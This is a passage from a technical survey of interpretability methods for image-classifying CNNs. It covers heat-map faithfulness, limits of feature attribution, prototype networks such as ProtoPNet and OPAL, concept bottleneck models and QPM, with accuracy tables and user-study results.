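| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
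| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM favoured the visible part but regularly highlighted the hidden animal too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simple network with random weights, that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight any part of the image that activates the filters, even if the later layers ignore it. HiResCAM's maps instead left too much of the image blank (61%, when only 24% was hidden), because the filters near the boundary draw on pixels further down.

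Grad-CAM's errors can also make its maps more attractive. Draelos and Carin showed workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of the same network side by side. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. In 80% of the judgements about sofas, they chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused, and in 13% they chose the HiResCAM map. In both networks tested, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better, on average, with the outlines of the objects. Tests of how well a heat map locates an object can therefore favour the less faithful method. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks, so it would do badly on such a test.

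This kind of error could be dangerous in medicine. Draelos and Carin give examples from chest scans in which Grad-CAM suggested that a network had relied on the heart and body wall to find a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM showed that it had used the lungs. Such a map might lead a doctor to reject a sound finding, or to accept a bad one if the error went the other way.

Researchers still use the earlier sanity checks as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from a transformer called HiT change a great deal under the weight-randomisation test, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test cannot establish that by itself, because Grad-CAM passes it too.

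### What attribution cannot tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Feature attribution gives each input, such as a pixel, a number for its importance. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the number it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that measures an input's effect in many combinations with other inputs.

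However, these properties make the importance scores depend on the baseline. Take a model with a single input, the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.6 in the image. In model A, the disease score equals the brightness. In model B, the score rises to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.3, then falls to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.6. Both models score 0 on the baseline and 0.6 on the image, so a complete method must assign the watermark an importance of 0.6 in both. Yet making the watermark slightly brighter than it is in the image raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B.

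Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any input to a moderately flexible model. For any two ways the output might respond to a small change in the input, there are two models that respond in those ways and get the same attribution. A user who knows only the attribution cannot be sure of telling the two models apart better than by guessing at random. Even an importance of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the input.

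The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, and trained networks may behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained CNNs on three collections of small images. They tested whether attributions could predict if brightening a pixel would raise the score, and if the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other methods all did about as well as guessing. These tests concerned single pixels, but people mostly use heat maps to find regions, which may be easier.

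Their alternative is to change the input many times and observe the output. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which the watermark matters, with no false alarms. Researchers who swapped the markers on chest X-rays, or photographed moles with and without ink, ran small versions of this test. Such tests also do not affect the model's accuracy, but someone has to think of the cue before it can be tested.

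### Do heat maps help people?

An imperfect heat map might still be useful. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments on whether heat maps help people perform tasks. They sometimes improved performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answers, than when people had to classify the images themselves. The choice of heat-map method had little effect. Müller also notes that methods with better faithfulness scores do not reliably help people more, so replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM may not make heat maps more useful.

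In tasks about the AI, heat maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), for example, participants predicted a classifier's answers. Heat maps made their predictions better when the classifier was wrong but worse when it was right. The paper concludes that the maps help people consider that the classifier might make mistakes.

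General doubt could produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and people expect it to be right on a random 90% of images. They would judge it correctly on 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 74% of all images. If heat maps made them expect success on only a random 80% of images, they would catch twice as many errors but judge only 68% of all images correctly. A heat map is useful as a warning only if it makes people doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones.

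When people were classifying images themselves, heat maps usually helped only if the AI was right. In some of the experiments that Müller cites, people with heat maps agreed uncritically with the AI's wrong answers, or trusted the AI more but didn't make better decisions with it.

Finding an unknown shortcut is harder still. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on images with artificial shortcuts, so that they knew which models relied on them. They then tested whether heat maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal a shortcut to a user who did not know what it was. All three were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

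*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a way to compare explanations of every type on this task. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, a user has to notice it and understand what it means. This was easier with the doctor and nurse classifier, because anyone can recognise a face in a heat map and guess why it might matter.

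### Has the cost disappeared?

For VGG-16, CAM explains the network's final step exactly but raises the error by two or three points. Grad-CAM doesn't change the error, but its maps may be unfaithful, highlighting regions that the network ignores.

Many later CNNs do not require this choice. Draelos and Carin note that residual networks and DenseNets, like GoogLeNet, already end in global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer. On these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map from the last convolutional layer, and it shows exactly how each position contributes to the score. Nobody has to alter the network, so explaining this last step does not reduce accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues presented CAM as a sacrifice of accuracy, but in the same paper they described residual networks as state of the art.

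The heat map doesn't reduce accuracy, but it explains only a small part of the CNN's decision. It is exact about positions in the last feature maps, but each position draws on a wide area of the image, and the map leaves out how the earlier layers produced those features. It may be enough to show that a CNN relies on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but not to explain why it classifies one dog as a husky and another as a malamute. Engineers have to change the convolutional layers too if they want an exact account that reaches back to the pixels, as in B-cos networks, whose heat maps follow from the model's own calculation. Such changes could reduce accuracy again.

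## How accurate are CNNs that decide by comparing image parts with examples?

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is a CNN that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed it so that the comparisons the user sees are the ones that produce the answer. A heat map can only mark a dog's head as important, but ProtoPNet also shows a head from the training set that it treats as similar.

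### From a photograph to a score

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN, such as VGG-16 or a residual network, and adds two layers with 1×1 filters. For a 224×224-pixel photograph, these layers produce a 7×7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one part of the image. A prototype is a list of the same length. Every class has ten prototypes, so a network for the 200 species in the CUB bird collection has 2,000.

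For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to each of the 49 lists in the grid, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then turns the distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. A distance of zero gives the highest possible score, log(1/ε), and a very large distance gives a score close to zero. Max pooling keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the photograph.

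In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is small enough to ignore, the formula can be rearranged to d² = 1 / (exp(similarity) − 1), which gives the distances:

| Prototype | Similarity | d² | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | 3.954 | 1 / (52.14 − 1) = 0.020 | 0.14 |
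| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 1 / (4.25 − 1) = 0.308 | 0.55 |

The wrong species is about four times as far away as the right one. Both distances are small, since two lists of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 can be up to √128, or about 11.3, apart. But the numbers aren't labeled, so a person can check that one distance is smaller than the other without learning which features of the two heads made it smaller.

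Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, with nearly all the weight on the ten prototypes of that class. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one part had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head, and another had a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing. The user can compare each part with its prototype and add up the weighted similarities.

ProtoPNet is transparent only in its last few steps. Classifying one bird takes 98,000 comparisons between lists of at least 128 numbers, which is too many for anyone to do by hand, and the lists come from convolutional layers that are as hard to follow as those of any other CNN.

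### How training produces the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to reduce this total:

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two costs. For one training image, the cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any of its 49 lists and any prototype of its own class. The separation cost is minus the smallest squared distance to any prototype of another class. The algorithm averages both over all the training images. If the two sparrow heads above were the nearest prototypes of each kind, that photograph would contribute 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. Reducing the total pulls images towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from the others.

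The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest list from any training image of the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to one position in one training photograph, so the software can show the user that part of the photograph. To find its boundaries, the software enlarges the map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the values.

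Projection could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that it leaves a correct answer unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, however, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9, which softmax turns into odds of about a million to one. Evidence that projection is harmless therefore has to come mostly from experiments. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained ProtoPNet and three similar networks and found that accuracy fell after projection in all four.

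The third stage adjusts only the weights of the final sum. Until then, each class score has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on all the others, so the two sparrow heads contribute 3.954 − (0.5 × 1.447) = 3.23 to the score for "clay-coloured sparrow". The third stage penalises weights on other classes' prototypes, which pushes most of them close to zero. If the weight on the Brewer's sparrow head were exactly zero, the contribution would be 3.954, and the user would have one less comparison to consider. This stage also improves accuracy. Its optimisation problem is convex, meaning that any minimum the algorithm reaches is the best one. This brings it close to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, unlike the training of the convolutional layers.

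### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary CNNs that had the same backbones and the same training images. These are their results for CUB, averaged over three runs:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary CNN | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
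| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was 0.8 points less accurate on average than the ordinary networks, and it gained accuracy only on the two backbones whose ordinary networks were weakest. Someone free to choose any backbone would compare the best ProtoPNet (80.2%) with the best ordinary CNN (82.3%), which classified about 120 more of the 5,794 test photographs correctly.

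On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy. Peng and colleagues found similar losses on the same dataset when they trained the networks themselves: 0.4 points with ResNet-50, 0.9 with VGG-19 and 2.9 with DenseNet-121. The loss was larger on a collection of chest X-rays, where ProtoPNet detected pneumonia with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

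Chen and colleagues also summed the class scores of three ProtoPNets, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as backbones. The combined network classified 84.8% of the birds and 91.4% of the cars correctly. B-CNN, one of the best black boxes of the time, scored 85.1% and 91.3%. But combining ordinary CNNs usually improves accuracy too, so a fairer comparison would be with a combination of three ordinary CNNs with the same backbones.

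Combining networks also makes the explanation longer. Each class has 30 prototypes instead of ten, and each of the three backbones measures distance in its own way. The result is still a scoring sheet of the same form, as Chen and colleagues argue, but a user who wants to know why one species scored higher than another has to read 60 comparisons.

The bird results also depend on boxes that people drew around the birds, which the researchers used to crop every training and test photograph. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets were 4 to 6 points less accurate, scoring between 72.7% and 75.7%. A combination of three reached 80.8%, while B-CNN reached 84.1%. In practice, someone would have to draw the box or train another network to do it, and that network would need its own explanation.

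### Later designs

Several research groups have tried to shorten the explanations or make the networks more accurate. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether one prototype is present and follows the matching branch, so it classifies a bird in at most ten steps. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, since many species have a similar wing or beak. PIP-Net first trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, so that patches that look alike to people activate the same prototypes. It then uses only a few prototypes per class. Its prototypes are feature maps, not stored training patches, and researchers illustrate them with the patches that activate them most.

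Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, introduced another such network and compared it with eight earlier interpretable designs. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of those, with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny as the baseline:

| Model | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs | Dogs | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
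| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

ProtoPool and PIP-Net match the baseline on birds and cars, the two image collections researchers have usually used to test these designs. On dogs, ProtoPool loses 13.6 points and PIP-Net loses 4.5. ProtoTree fails almost completely on flowers, as other researchers have also found. Testing only on birds and cars therefore makes the loss of accuracy look smaller and more predictable than it is.

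However, some of the losses in the table may be overstated. Carretero and colleagues took the earlier designs' results from published papers where they could, and ProtoPNet's 79.2% on birds is the same figure Chen and colleagues reported with the older ResNet-34, so part of the five-point loss may come from that backbone.

OPAL is the only design in the comparison that beat the baseline on all five collections. Across nine backbones and five collections, it matched or improved on the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points, and never lost more than one point. But some of the ordinary networks were weak. The ResNet-50 baseline scored 72.6% on birds and 71.9% on cars, whereas Peng and colleagues got 81.2% and 86.3% from an ordinary ResNet-50. OPAL's version scored 80.8% and 84.3%, slightly below that stronger baseline.

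### Where OPAL's accuracy comes from

OPAL gives each class five feature maps. At every position in the image, all the maps for all the classes compete through a softmax, so a strong value in one map lowers the others. The network keeps the highest value in each map. Each class has an ideal pattern of these values, called an anchor, in which its own five are equal and all the others are zero. The network chooses the class whose anchor is closest to the values it kept. The explanation is the five places where the winning class's maps peaked.

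Carretero and colleagues tested what each part of the design contributes by switching parts on and off in a ConvNeXt-Tiny. The full design was on average 1.6 points more accurate than the baseline. A version with the anchors, but without the competition or the peaks, was 1.3 points more accurate than the baseline. This version averages each map over the whole image, so its evidence does not come from a single place. Most of the gain therefore comes from the anchors, which an opaque network could also use. Tying the evidence to particular places changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +1.1 points across the five collections.

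This is good evidence that a network can show which parts of an image it used without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence about networks that compare image parts with examples, because OPAL does not compare anything with stored parts of training images. The researchers illustrate each map with patches from other photographs that activate it, but those patches are not used in the calculation.

Peng and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy in a similar way. They blame ProtoPNet's losses on the requirement that each prototype match a single small patch. Their network, DProtoNet, draws its prototypes from the whole grid and averages them over several altered copies of an image. On birds and cars, its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below the ordinary CNNs to 2.4 points above them. But such a prototype no longer corresponds to one patch, so a separate procedure is needed afterwards to identify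 which regions mattered, which again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful.

### Ten reasons or one?

Several prototypes may respond to the same part of the bird, so a scoring sheet with ten entries may hold fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to cluster on the single region that best separates the classes. *Diverse by Design* (2026) proposes measures of this redundancy, which it notes earlier prototype networks lacked.

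Carretero and colleagues also measured how much a class's prototypes overlap, with a score of 0% if they all peak at different positions and 100% if they all peak at the same one. Without the competition between maps, the score was 77% on birds, so five prototypes typically pointed to only two places. With the competition, it fell to 1.7%. The version without competition was slightly more accurate on two of the five collections, so the overlap would not have been noticeable from accuracy alone.

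### Prototypes in medicine

Medical researchers have taken up prototypes quickly. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that use them with medical images, more than four-fifths of them published since 2024. Of the 101 studies they examined in detail, only 26 give explanations based on image parts or whole cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. Many of the other 75 use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from a small number of labelled scans.

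Le and colleagues warn that comparing an image with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. Its interpretability depends on what the prototypes represent and whether anyone has checked this.

### Does "similar" mean what it seems to mean?

ProtoPNet compares image parts as lists of numbers, so parts it scores as similar may not look similar to the user. Chen and colleagues give some evidence that they do. The patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

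In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network and people agree on which patches look similar. They showed that changes too small to see could make a ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head with another bird's stomach while still naming the right species. In 93% of the photographs they tried with a ResNet-34 backbone, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place.

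In their second experiment, they saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person. This could happen by accident if a collection came from two sources. With ResNet-34, the network classified 82.1% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, and 46.1% when none were. It had learned to use compression as a shortcut, because compression alone ruled out half the species.

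The explanations did not reveal this shortcut. They showed parts of a bird matched with similar-looking parts of training birds, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers used uncompressed copies of the same photographs. A prototype network's explanations might therefore reveal a cue in one place, such as the metal tokens on chest X-rays, but can fail to show one spread over the whole image.

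Both faults can be partly fixed, but fixing the first lowers accuracy much more. Compressing random training images largely removed the second problem, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was 77.7%, compared with 79.6% for a normally trained ProtoPNet. To reduce the first problem, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the network on altered images. The share of photographs with a movable match fell from 93% to 27%, but accuracy fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. Ordinary CNNs also lose accuracy when engineers train them to resist such changes, so the loss is not unique to prototypes, but anyone who needs explanations that withstand tampering has to accept it.

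### Birds that resemble cars

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a network that classified bird species with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from photographs of cars. The network's explanations showed parts of birds next to parts of cars, with high similarity scores.

Such a network can work because the final calculation uses only the lists of numbers. If a patch of a car produces nearly the same list as a bird's wing, it can replace the wing with little effect on the answer. Such a match is not surprising, because a network trained only on birds is never trained to tell cars from birds. The accuracy of a prototype network is therefore no evidence that its pictures explain its answers.

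The 85% figure may not hold for a CNN, because the network in this example, ProtoViT, is a transformer and measures similarity by the angle between lists rather than the distance. But ProtoPNet has the same weakness, since it also compares lists from an opaque backbone and attaches a picture to each prototype afterwards. Baniecki and Biecek chose the car pictures deliberately, whereas ProtoPNet normally takes its prototypes from training images of the right species, and the cluster cost pulls images of that species towards them. The example therefore shows that similar lists can come from very different pictures, but not how often this happens in a network that nobody has manipulated.

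### How people use the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The explanations came from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. The researchers used pictures of birds and hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

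In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct species chosen from four |
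| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted fewer wrong answers with ProtoPNet's explanations than with Grad-CAM's, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In the second task, people did better with Grad-CAM, although its heat maps are not part of the network's own calculation.

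These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the explanations help people spot wrong answers. If a ProtoPNet is right about 80 of 100 birds, people would accept about 59 of its right answers and 11 of its wrong ones. About 15% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, instead of 20%, but they would also have rejected about 31 answers, most of them right. The ensemble of transformers described earlier more than halved its error rate by leaving out the fifth of images on which it was least confident. The two tests used different images and models, but a simple confidence score seems to be at least as good for spotting errors.

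Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet they found no statistically significant relationship, though the data were too limited to rule one out.

Even so, people valued the explanations. Participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving. They were thus willing to give up more accuracy in return for explanations than Chen and colleagues ever found ProtoPNet to lose, even though those explanations had led them to accept most of its mistakes.

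The participants were not bird experts, and only 50 people took part in each test. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people are unreliable when rating a vague quality such as similarity on a fine scale. It also objects that the study hid the similarity scores and split the prototypes up by class, so participants did not see how the network reached its answer.

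This is a fair criticism of the comparison with Grad-CAM, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies struggled with the full versions. ProtoTree's complete tree for birds has 511 decision points. Participants saw the network's own decisions for the earlier steps and made only the last two themselves. If people need the full explanation to judge an answer but cannot follow it, the network is not interpretable in practice.

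### Replies and repairs

Researchers who build prototype networks stress that the explanations are faithful. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which presents an improved ProtoPNet, gives this as a main attraction of the design. The experiments above do not contradict the claim for the final sum, since the similarity scores do determine the answer. The critics argue that a person can misread a faithful score. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototypes are generally useful and describe their paper as a call for caution.

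The rectangles around the patches are less certain than the scores. Peng and colleagues point out that no complete theory supports the assumption that a peak in the enlarged similarity map marks the part of the photograph that mattered. Each position in the 7-by-7 grid draws on a much wider area of the photograph, so the evidence may lie partly outside the rectangle.

Some fixes aim to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. PIP-Net, for example, trains on altered copies of images. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) describes a network whose prototypes look more like the images they explain, scoring 17% better on average than those of the best earlier design. The scores came from two computer measures of visual similarity, because asking people on that scale was not feasible.

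Visual resemblance may be the wrong goal, however. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six general-purpose vision models and found that the more interpretable ones agreed better with people about broad similarity, such as whether two things belong to the same category. Agreement about fine visual detail seemed to matter much less. Six models are too few to settle the question, and the study did not directly concern prototypes. But a patch with the right colour and texture may puzzle a user if it shows a different part of the bird.

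*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the training labels. ProtoPNet learns only from species names, so its prototypes may capture any pattern that recurs in the pictures, whether or not people have a word for it. The paper attaches prototypes to named concepts, so that a user can check whether the pictures for "red eye" really show red eyes. Unlike ProtoPNet, this method needs someone to supply the concepts.

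## How accurate are CNNs that decide through named concepts or a few features?

Engineers can train a CNN to detect properties they have named, such as a red eye or a wing bar, and to predict the label from those properties, instead of letting it learn its own prototypes. They can also leave the features unnamed but limit each class to so few that a person can inspect them all.

### From image to concepts to label

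A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. A CNN predicts a score for each concept on a human-written list, and a small second network, often just a weighted sum, predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this idea after end-to-end networks had become more accurate than earlier versions. They say this history created the impression of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

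They tested it on the CUB birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray models predicted ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and then graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in three ways:

- In independent training, the CNN learns to predict the concepts, and the label step learns from their true values. In use, the label step receives the CNN's predictions, mistakes included.
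- In sequential training, the label step learns from the CNN's predictions, so it can allow for the CNN's usual mistakes.
- In joint training, both steps learn together by minimising label loss + λ × concept loss. A small λ lets the CNN bend the concepts towards whatever helps with the label.

| Network | Birds classified correctly | Typical error in knee grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent concept model | 76.0% | 0.435 |
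| Sequential concept model | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint concept model | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary CNN | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary CNN that also learns to predict the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

On birds, the joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary CNN, and the other two were more than six points less accurate. These figures understate the accuracy lost by deciding through concepts, because the concept models learned from attribute labels that the ordinary CNN never had. The network in the last row had the same labels but did not have to decide through them, and it was 3.7 points more accurate than the joint model.

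Concept bottleneck models graded knees with no loss of accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary CNN. Radiologists assign the grade using the signs that serve as the model's concepts, so the list of concepts probably leaves out little that matters. The accuracy lost to a concept bottleneck therefore seems to depend on how completely the concepts determine the label.

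### Correcting a concept

A user of a concept model can change a concept's score and see how this affects the answer. If a radiologist thinks an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set the bone spur score to "absent", and the model will grade the knee again.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes were corrected. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and all birds of a species had the same attributes.

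Models that respond well to correction can be less accurate without it. In the knee task, the independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly worse than the others when none were. In the bird task, the joint model predicted labels from raw concept scores, which have no set value that means a concept is present. A version that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but without them it was 77.6% accurate, compared with 80.1% for the version that used raw scores.

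One knee model got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Koh and colleagues had trained it with a very small λ, and its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose the only concepts are "black wings" and "black bill", and crows and ravens have both. The two birds then have the same true values, so no rule based on those values can separate them. But joint training might lead the CNN to score "black wings" at 0.99 for crows and 0.80 for ravens, and the label step could then separate the birds with a cut-off at 0.9.

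Accuracy would rise, and a check of the concepts would find no errors, because both scores still count as "yes". But the explanation would be misleading, since the model would be telling the birds apart by a difference in scores that has nothing to do with their wings. If a user confirmed that a raven's wings were black by setting the score to 1, the model would classify the bird as a crow.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the original design as prone to leakage. One remedy adds a separate path from image to label, so that the network is less likely to pass extra information through the concepts. But the added path is a black box, and it may undo a user's correction to a concept by using that concept independently.

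### Concepts without concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive. Label-free versions avoid the labelling by using a model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Anyone can add a concept by typing a phrase such as "red eye". CLIP turns the phrase and the photograph into two lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists serves as the concept score.

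Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, checked such scores against the attributes people had recorded for each CUB photograph. The AUC was 0.565, barely better than guessing. Yet a model that used these scores to identify the species was right 83.2% of the time. This is possible because the scores are 312 different weighted sums of CLIP's description of the image, which together can preserve much of that description even if nearly every attribute name is wrong.

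To detect such cases, Panousis and Marcos propose a measure called Clarity. It combines sparsity (the share of concepts that are switched off for an image), precision (the share of active concepts that are really there) and accuracy on the final label:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

This is a harmonic mean, so one very low value makes the whole score low. A model with a sparsity of 0.966, a precision of 0.538 and an accuracy of 0.775 scores 3 / (1.04 + 1.86 + 1.29) = 0.72.

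They compared three methods of learning which concepts to switch off, using concept scores either from CLIP or from a predictor trained on the attribute labels. These are the results for birds with the larger of two CLIP models:

| Source of concept scores | Method | Accuracy | Active concepts per photograph | Precision | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
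| CLIP | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 8 | 18% | 0.37 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18% | 0.38 |
| Attribute labels | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 49 | 34% | 0.56 |
| Attribute labels | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47% | 0.67 |
| Attribute labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model uses about 51 concepts to explain a bird, and roughly eight of them are correct. The clearest model is 5.7 points less accurate but uses only about 11 concepts, of which roughly six are correct. Panousis and Marcos repeated the comparison on photographs of scenes and with a smaller CLIP model. The most accurate of the three methods was not the clearest in any of the eight combinations of image collection, CLIP model and source of scores.

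The CLIP models in this study were transformers, so the study is only indirect evidence about CNNs. Some of the "wrong" concepts may also be errors in the attribute labels, which Koh and colleagues found so noisy that they gave each bird the attributes recorded for most birds of its species.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and tended to be lower for more accurate models. High average trust doesn't mean that people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

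### Five features per class

An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 features, each the average of one feature map. Every class score is a weighted sum of all of them, so a full account of how the network scores an image as a Bronzed Cowbird has 2,048 terms. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (*QPM*, 2025) cut the sum to five terms. They chose five because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

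QPM stands for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model. Engineers build one in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary CNN, with an added penalty that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image.
2. An optimisation program selects 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns five of them to each class. No two classes may have the same five.
3. They train the CNN further with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that share them.

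The program in the second stage looks for the selection that maximises

(correlation of features with their assigned classes) − (similarity among selected features) + (bonus for features that respond to a small area)

where each part is a sum over the features or pairs concerned. Fifty features can form more than two million different sets of five, so even ImageNet's 1,000 classes can easily have one each. The search takes about 11 hours for ImageNet and usually less than four for birds. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the approach to a general-purpose vision model.

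In the finished model, every assigned feature has a weight of exactly 1, and a class score is the sum of five numbers. On average, each feature is assigned to 20 of the 200 bird species, which makes it less likely to become a detector for one species.

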